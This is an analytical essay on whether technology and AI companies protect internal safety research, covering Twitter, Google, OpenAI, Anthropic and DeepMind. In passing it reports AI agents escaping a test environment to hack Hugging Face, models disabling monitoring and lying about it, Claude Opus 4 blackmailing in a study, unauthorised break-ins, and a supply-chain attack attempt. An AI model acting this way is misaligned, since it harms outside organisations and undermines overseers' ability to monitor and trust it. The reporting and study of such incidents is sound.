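Twitter's study of how its ranking affected political content is the best example of protection among the three companies, because no outsider could have run the experiment and Twitter was under no legal order to reveal it. Twitter also let its researchers publish in a journal with university co-authors. Still, the finding was less unwelcome than it looks. American conservatives had accused Twitter for years of hiding their views, so a study showing that ranking helped the right was useful to the company. A result showing that ranking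 helped the left would have been a harder test of whether its leaders would protect unwelcome research.

Twitter had allowed publication in a somewhat harder case in May 2021, when its team reported that the company's photo-cropping tool favoured women over men by 8% and white people over Black people by 4%, compared with equal treatment. The company had already begun to let users see whole photographs. Users had also noticed the problem the previous autumn and posted their own demonstrations, so suppressing the study would have done little to protect the company.

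Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and dismissed its top executives. On 4 November, little more than a year after the study of political ranking came out, he cut about half the staff, including Chowdhury and nearly all of the ethics team. Musk was trying to save money, and there is no evidence that he was punishing the team for its findings. But no one who had backed the team was left to argue for keeping it, and Musk had made no promise to it.

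Musk could not withdraw the published paper from the journal, and others can still learn from its method. But only the company can decide which users get a ranked feed, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment to see whether the bias has grown or disappeared since Musk took over.

### How far the cases can be compared

| Case | Main backer | What the work said | What happened to it | What happened to the group |
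|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, language models | Bengio, the team's manager | Larger models have neglected costs | Google refused approval; it appeared through an outside co-author | Both leaders gone within three months; team moved |
| Facebook, leaked research | Chakrabarti, for the civic team | Ranking and Instagram harm some users | Executives read it; Haugen disclosed it | Civic team dispersed |
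| Facebook, Project Mercury | Not publicly known | Users felt better after a week away | Meta stopped the work without publishing | Not publicly known |
| Twitter, political ranking | Chowdhury and top executives | Ranking favoured the right in six countries of seven | Twitter published it | New owner dismissed nearly all of it |

The researchers at Google and Twitter both had a sympathetic manager, but only the manager at Twitter had the agreement of the people above her. This suggests that research needs the support of whoever can refuse its release. But the findings also differed. Google's paper questioned a technology in which the company was investing heavily, whereas Twitter's helped the company answer its critics. With only two cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of the sponsor from the effect of the finding.

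These cases also cannot show how often technology companies suppress research. Dean said in December 2020 that Google had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Reuters knew of at least three papers in which Google had asked for its technology to be treated more favourably. If all three were among the 200, they would make up at most 1.5% of them. But Reuters could know only about papers that somebody was willing to tell a reporter about, and Dean's figure leaves out every paper that Google stopped.

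Successful protection seldom gets reported either, and Bengio may have talked Google out of objections several times before 2020. Twitter's success is well known mainly because the company announced it. Google and Facebook may have had many successes that they didn't announce, so the table doesn't show that sponsors there usually fail. The cases do show that a supportive manager can lose control of a paper within weeks, and that even the chief executive's support at Twitter lasted only until someone else bought the company.

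## What happened to safety and economics research at OpenAI?

Twitter's ethics team lost its backers when a new owner dismissed them. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, a safety team lost its most powerful backer after he tried to remove the chief executive. OpenAI closed that team in May 2024. By October 2026 it had also split up two more teams, moved its economists under a new boss and dismissed three safety researchers. These events were of different kinds, and the evidence is much better for some than for others, although critics often present them as one story of a company turning against its own researchers.

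### A promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, board member and chief scientist, led it with another researcher, Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the problem and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date".

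Safety researchers need a lot of computing power because they test their ideas by training and running large models. Product teams want the same chips. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in *The New Yorker* in April 2026 that the promised computing power could be worth more than a billion dollars, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Leike told them the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool".

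The team doesn't seem to have received anything like 20%. Six people familiar with its work all told Kahn this for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. Four people told *The New Yorker* that the team had 1–2% of the company's computing power, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work.

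It is harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table applies each version to an invented figure of 1,000 chips secured by July 2023.

| Meaning of the promise | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year |
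|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 200 | 200 |
| 5% every year | 50 | 50 |
| Most of it at the end | 10–20 | 140–170 |

If the company still had 1,000 chips a year later, a team with 1–2% of them would have had 10–20. That would break the promise in the first two versions but keep it in the third. OpenAI could also have counted safety work elsewhere in the company towards the promise, since its announcement said it expected many teams to contribute.

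### The vote against Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman himself. He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever, who had publicly expressed regret for his part, left the board. Some reports suggested that Sutskever was still leading the Superalignment team from home, but Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and had no role in directing the team.

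Five of these sources said chips became harder to get after the vote. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner was a member of the team and an ally of Sutskever, and Pavel Izmailov had worked on the team earlier. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

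Sutskever left the company in May, and Leike resigned within days. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes short of computing power. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, the company described this as integrating the group more deeply into its research.

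Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models already under development and less theoretical work on future ones. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which is more useful. But if OpenAI's leaders had changed their minds, they could have said so when they stopped meeting the team's requests, instead of leaving the promise in place.

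The announcement, the staff changes and Leike's complaint are on the record. The 1–2% figure, the repeated refusals and the change after November 2023 come from anonymous sources. Some of them feared for their jobs. Others feared losing their company shares, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back shares from anyone who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about this provision, and that the company had never used it and was changing the paperwork. Still, the agreements are a good reason to take anonymous accounts seriously. However, the two groups of sources may overlap, so there could be far fewer than ten witnesses.

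### A weakened sponsor or an empty promise?

Kahn's sources agree that the team never came close to getting the 20% it was promised, and Murati reportedly told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. Sutskever's standing was therefore not enough to get the team its chips even before November 2023. His loss of standing cannot explain most of the shortfall, though it could explain why the shortfall got worse.

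Even that is uncertain, because with quarterly budgets the team can have had only one or two before the vote and perhaps two after it. Product teams presumably also wanted more chips each quarter. If Sutskever had doubted Altman for a year, the two may already have been on bad terms when the company made the promise.

But Sutskever mattered so much because Leike had only a vague promise, made in an announcement, that managers could interpret as they liked. If OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power each year and let someone outside management check it, the team would not have needed a powerful person to argue for its chips every quarter. When the Soviet geneticists' host institute tried to take back their two buildings, the geneticists kept them because a written agreement named the buildings.

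No one has said that OpenAI cut the team's resources because it disliked a result. The company published the team's main paper, from December 2023, on getting a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. Managers seem to have preferred to use the chips for something else. That is not suppression, but it is not ordinary budgeting either, because OpenAI had publicly promised otherwise.

Safety staff kept leaving after the team closed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher who had given up his shares to criticise the company, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained by August 2024. He told Fortune (2024) that the departures were not coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

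### Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on how well the company and the rest of the world were preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI split up his AGI Readiness team.

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He had already told them what he thought was missing. He wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from someone paid by the industry. He also wanted more freedom to publish. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules,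 but said the constraints had "become too much" for him.

He complained that OpenAI had become so prominent that people examined its publications from many angles, which made it hard for him to write about everything he thought important. He did not accuse anyone of stopping a particular paper. This kind of scrutiny can hold up a lot of research even if each reviewer rarely objects. If six departments review every draft and each independently objects to one in 20, about 26% of drafts will meet at least one objection. An author who wants to avoid objections will choose safer subjects.

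Researchers also had some idea of what annoyed the chief executive. According to Fortune (2024), Altman had been angry about a paper by Helen Toner, a board member who later voted to remove him. An ordinary employee had little reason to expect gentler treatment than a board member.

Most of Brundage's team joined other groups, and some of its projects went to a new team called Mission Alignment, under Josh Achiam. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded that team too, moving its members elsewhere and giving Achiam another job. Any project that had gone from Brundage to Achiam therefore needed a third team within a year and a half. The work may have continued, but the researchers would have had to persuade a new manager to support it each time.

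### The economists get a new boss

OpenAI's economists belonged to the AGI Readiness team until it broke up, then moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's first chief economist. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, a summary of that report, describes Lehane as an expert in damage control who once worked for President Bill Clinton.

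The economists had a new reporting line as well as a new manager, and their findings now went up to an executive whose job was to improve how governments and the public saw OpenAI. That encourages the shading Prendergast described, because the economists could easily have guessed that a head of global affairs would dislike a forecast of mass unemployment.

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and being the company's "de facto advocacy arm". *WIRED*'s four sources said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings, such as how many jobs AI might replace. They also said that at least one other member of the team had left. Under Chatterji, the team reported that AI could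 save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should build solutions and not only publish on hard subjects, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*. This is a poor reason to publish less, even though a company that may put people out of work probably should do more than write papers about it. Governments would most need a forecast of job losses while nobody had a solution. Managers could also delay an unwelcome finding indefinitely by saying that the solution was not ready.

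The case against OpenAI would be stronger if the published accounts named a finding that managers refused to release, but they describe only reluctance and a farewell message. The economists may have had little unfavourable evidence to publish. They may also have stopped looking for it, in which case there would be no suppressed study for reporters to find.

### Two warnings before a hack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The New York Times* later found that two employees had emailed executives months earlier to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of the report, says executives replied that the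 tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but added that it needed to move faster. The newspaper saw the messages, which are better evidence than anyone's memory. The two employees could write what they thought and they reached the right people, but they lacked someone with enough power to delay a test.

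### Three dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI had allowed METR to examine some of its records. Wang had signed a letter asking for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up.

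The three had also argued inside the company against designs that would make models harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff had used this written reasoning to investigate the hack. A model that did more of its reasoning without writing it down might perform better but would be harder to check. Balesni wrote a proposal that companies agree not to build such models, and says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

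On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique of this sort. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI started looking for the source of the leak. According to *The Wall Street Journal*'s account, republished by Mint, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings held at the same time.

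The two sides disagree about why. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says managers told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says they told her it was for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year before, opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately reported it. All three deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They also say they received no written explanation.

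KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR the three had broken its rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said that Signal, the app they had used, was not an approved channel, but that this was not the only reason it fired them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a note in which the company's research leaders wrote that they had "championed their voices" and agreed with them about keeping models monitorable. The leaders gave no details, saying that they generally kept employment matters private.

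OpenAI's version is plausible. Someone appeared to have leaked, and model designs are valuable secrets that Anthropic, a rival developer, also excludes from what its staff may share with METR. An investigator would naturally start with employees who often talked to outsiders, whatever their opinions. But some of these researchers had been given that task, so the people who were most useful to the evaluators also became the easiest to suspect. (Disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Sutskever had used them in 2023 to send the board his evidence against Altman.)

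Comparing how OpenAI treated other people who did the same things would help to judge the two versions. Investigators questioned more than these three employees. The researchers' suspicions would look much stronger if others who had never argued about safety had used disappearing messages and kept their jobs, whereas OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger if it had also dismissed product engineers for the same conduct. Only the company has these records. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked it what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anybody else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

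Even the researchers are not certain of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation by paranoid, sleep-deprived people.

Korbak learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who might have been expected to defend him. Similarly, DeNoble's managers at Philip Morris praised his work and then shut down his laboratory. The dismissals at OpenAI may discourage colleagues from speaking to outsiders, whoever was right about the rules. If employees cannot tell which outside conversations led to the dismissals, it is safest for them to have none. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but at least some of them probably do feel that way.

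### A resignation over speed

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI that autumn. He had helped draft its policy for dealing with dangerous abilities in new models, called the preparedness framework, and had overseen safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company relied on releasing systems, then strengthening safeguards when problems appeared. He wanted something closer to the safety practices of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

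Robinson blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" among very successful people. His main complaint was that OpenAI moved too fast, not that it censored his reports. A company can publish an honest account of a model's dangers and release the model anyway. His essay, like the two employees' warnings, is therefore a complaint about what executives did with safety work once they had it. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* notes that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, had already left.

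### What OpenAI has published against itself

OpenAI has also published a good deal that embarrasses it. In August 2026 it admitted that its staff had noticed models reaching the open internet by late May, and that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, describe this as the company's fullest public account of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research publish a report on how its agents had behaved. In October it disclosed two cases in which models had disabled monitoring systems during a task. In one case, the model reportedly lied about having done so.

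Some of these disclosures are better evidence of openness than others. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the hack, because Hugging Face had its own records and outsiders were searching for more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. Disclosing the two cases of disabled monitoring is stronger evidence of openness, because outsiders would probably never have learned of them. The same is true of unflattering test results in launch reports, when only OpenAI could have run the tests.

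OpenAI's public account still has gaps. METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings from a later pilot project. Greg Casar, the congressman who led the House Democrats' letter, complained in September that the company had not released the agents' logs (Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026)). According to the October letter, OpenAI's reply to an earlier inquiry had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. On this evidence, OpenAI seems more willing to describe what its models did wrong than what its executives had been told, as one would expect if managers mainly protect themselves.

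OpenAI also says it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to the House Democrats' letter, it had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. A pause is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than a blog post, so it is stronger evidence that safety work can change decisions there. But this pause came after the hack had caused a national panic. The two employees did not get the better monitoring that was all they had asked for before anyone outside the company knew there was a problem.

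### Four kinds of event

| What happened | To whom | What is on the record | What is disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starved of resources | Superalignment, 2023–24 | OpenAI promised 20%; Leike said the team was short of computing power | How much it received, and whether supply fell after Sutskever's vote |
| Limited in publishing | Brundage, 2024; economists, 2025 | Brundage found the constraints too much | Whether managers held back economic findings because they were unfavourable |
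| Reorganised | Superalignment and AGI Readiness, 2024; Mission Alignment, 2026 | OpenAI dispersed all three teams | How much of their work continued elsewhere |
| Dismissed | Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, 2024; Balesni, Korbak and Wang, 2026 | OpenAI accused the first two of leaking and the other three of mishandling sensitive information | Whether they did so, and whether that was the real reason |

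Of the four rows, only the limits on publishing directly concern findings, and the evidence for them is mostly second-hand. The reorganisations are the best documented but also the easiest to explain innocently. Commercial pressure alone could have caused the shortage of chips, and a company can dismiss someone for breaking a rule while being glad to see a critic go. The four rows together therefore do not prove suppression.

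Superalignment ended when both its leaders resigned, AGI Readiness when Brundage did, and Mission Alignment when Achiam changed jobs. Each time, OpenAI dispersed the team instead of putting someone else in charge. Brundage and Achiam may have moved on because they knew their teams were about to close. Unlike OpenAI's teams, the Soviet geneticists' department survived Kurchatov's death, because Alexandrov took over his institute and wanted to keep the department.

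## Is the chief executive's backing enough? Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the leaders of the safety teams that the company closed. A team should be more secure if the chief executive is its sponsor, and two of OpenAI's main rivals seem to offer that. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, which presents itself as putting safety first, according to Scripps News. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, often warns about the dangers of AI. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, has backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

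A sponsor at the top can shield any finding that only his subordinates dislike. But if he dislikes a finding himself, the researchers have no manager above him to turn to. Amodei probably does not mind evidence that AI is dangerous, because it supports what he tells governments. He would have more reason to resist evidence that Anthropic is adding to the danger, or that it should let its rivals overtake it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". The idea is that Anthropic shows other developers how to build AI responsibly, which he thinks works far better if it is among the leaders. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company can set an example from second place.

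The kind of backing also matters. A chief executive can fund safety research without allowing unwelcome findings to be published, and even when they are published, may not act on them.

### Paying for safety research

Both companies almost certainly fund safety research. Anthropic has teams working on alignment, on safeguards against misuse, and on testing its models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's alignment and safety team, led by Rohin Shah, was hiring in 2026.

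It is much harder to say whether the companies spend enough on safety research. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, pointed to Anthropic's deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and to the large amounts it spends on speeding up its own AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business. They may be, but the safety teams still have to keep up with the work this spending supports. OpenAI's Superalignment team also published research while it was short of chips, so publishing doesn't show that a team has enough resources.

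### Blackmail and break-ins

Anthropic has published a good deal of bad news about its own models. In 2025 it released a study in which 16 models from several developers each worked as an agent for a fictional company. Each model could read the company's emails, where it found a threat to replace it or a conflict with its assigned goals. In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs.

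Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) points out that the researchers deliberately left the models few alternatives, so the figure does not describe everyday use. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test, but cautioned that they might have known about the test beforehand.

Anthropic could have dropped the blackmail study without any outsider noticing. But the study also tested rivals' models, and its result supported Amodei's warnings, so publishing it probably did him little harm.

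More embarrassingly, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems three times during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's system had left it online.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company looked for such cases. Staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins. In August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, or about 2%. They found nothing else as serious.

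Anthropic told the victims and admitted that its first search had failed. But staff discovered the failure because they were preparing to show the records to an outsider. Otherwise, they might not have searched again. The final check relied partly on Claude to judge what other Claude models had done.

Anthropic described the break-ins differently to different audiences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a letter to Congress, which it later walked back, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfiguration and said they were not evidence of misaligned goals. The misconfiguration was real, but a member of Congress who read only the letter would not have learned what worried the researchers. Amodei accepted that Anthropic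 could have handled this better.

The UK AI Security Institute disclosed another incident in August. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic then restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The attack was already public, but Anthropic could have kept quiet about how much worse its own model was.

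Anthropic also publishes risk reports that estimate how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

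This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic releases bad news about how its models behave. Its letter to Congress suggests that it does so less reliably when the news might lead to regulation or blame, though a single letter is limited evidence.

### What METR could tell the public

METR's reviews are a better test, because outsiders chose what to criticise. For the first review, METR's researchers read the internal version of the August risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and the researchers changed none of their conclusions.

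Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk could rise as models become more capable, even if Anthropic's safety work stays as good as it is now.

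Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since describing a hole in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it. Still, the public got a more reassuring picture than the company's staff did. Readers learned this only because Anthropic showed METR the examples and let it publish the criticism, so the review is evidence of openness as well as secrecy.

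METR's next subject was closer to what Amodei might not want to hear. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the increase. Amodei had been telling the industry to slow down since September.

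Anthropic let METR publish these conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, accepted that this made the findings harder for others to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but either would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

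The two sides also disagreed about what the speed-up meant. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how far AI has taken over AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had also been passed. Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not trigger this part of the policy.

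thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic could not have been confident of this after METR's report. He concedes that METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, although he thinks the two are similar. The decision may have been correct. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it in 2026, and judges for itself whether a model has reached it. METR had already objected to one such judgement. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* for February, it said the company had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

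### Two people who left and one who stayed

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's research on safeguards until he resigned on 9 February 2026. In a letter that he sent to colleagues and posted online, he wrote that the world was "in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not say why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The letter suggests that he had seen the company compromise, but the compromises could have concerned product launches rather than research.

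Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, was much blunter when he resigned in September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". In an interview with *The New York Times*, republished by *The Irish Times*, he said that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had convinced him that companies were developing models much faster than they could control them. In these statements he complained about the speed of development and did not describe any study that managers had suppressed.

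The reaction of Coxon's colleagues is more relevant to self-censorship. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." Anthropic's employees apparently felt free to say such things to each other but had been more careful in public. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, thought people in the industry had been afraid of seeming too alarmist. Employees can have that fear even without a hostile boss. It may even be worse at a company whose leaders share their concern, because an employee who goes public can seem to be embarrassing allies.

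On the day Coxon posted his resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. At least one senior researcher could therefore say this while still working there. But Hubinger was giving an opinion about AI in general, and he judged current models to be low-risk. His view also doesn't contradict anything Amodei has built the company on. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for a slowdown or warned of extinction that week, so Hubinger's post is weak evidence that Anthropic tolerates dissent better than its rivals do.

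### Getting a paper out of Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind built its reputation on published research. In April 2025, seven current and former scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that some papers now had to wait six months and that researchers needed several people's approval to publish.

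The scientists said the purpose was to protect the company's lead. That is a good reason to keep a new training method secret, but some of the papers would have given rivals little to copy. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and also work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which Google might have been expected to welcome. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid public arguments of any kind.

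Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack and defend AI models, had left the company a month earlier. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that approval had become considerably harder to get, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He praised his immediate managers for supporting him in every way they could and blamed the leaders above them. In 2020, Bengio had similarly supported the work of Google's Ethical AI team but could not approve its paper.

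Carlini pointed out that outsiders looking at his publications would have thought he had no problem. A less established researcher might have given up on the same papers, which would then be missing from any count of publications.

Carlini moved to Anthropic after more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff, from founders to junior researchers. The conversations persuaded him that the company treated safety as research to publish and not as a competitive advantage. He admitted he had received special assurances and said he did not trust any company completely. His comparison with Google is uneven, because he judged Google on seven years of experience and Anthropic on what people had told him.

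These accounts concern DeepMind's research as a whole, or security. Shah's safety team has continued to publish. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described Google as "paranoid" about anything it says it is doing. He meant this partly as praise, because he finds a cautious company's statements easier to believe. But the same caution could make it slow to release an unflattering result. For example, Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* that in August 2025 lawmakers made this accusation over a late safety report on one of the company's models.

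The evidence that Google DeepMind lets its researchers publish unwelcome findings is therefore weaker than the evidence that Anthropic does. The evidence that Google DeepMind suppresses safety findings is not strong either, since most of it comes from anonymous scientists and concerns other kinds of research.

### Acting on a warning

In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help someone make biological weapons. Competitors were launching models, and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He delayed the release by almost a week for further tests. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says the staff then concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared.

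Amodei gave his staff a very different answer from the one two OpenAI employees got when they asked for better monitoring in 2026. He listened to his staff before any outsider knew of a problem, although he had a financial reason not to. But the tests came out well, so he never had to decide what to do with a bad result.

He made a larger sacrifice in 2026. By his account, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. He thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

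On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He was therefore acting on a general worry rather than a particular finding.

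WPXI reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But with companies this close, a delay that sets one of them back may do little to postpone dangerous AI if its competitors carry on.

It is also hard to check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. But Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even the critic believes there was some delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

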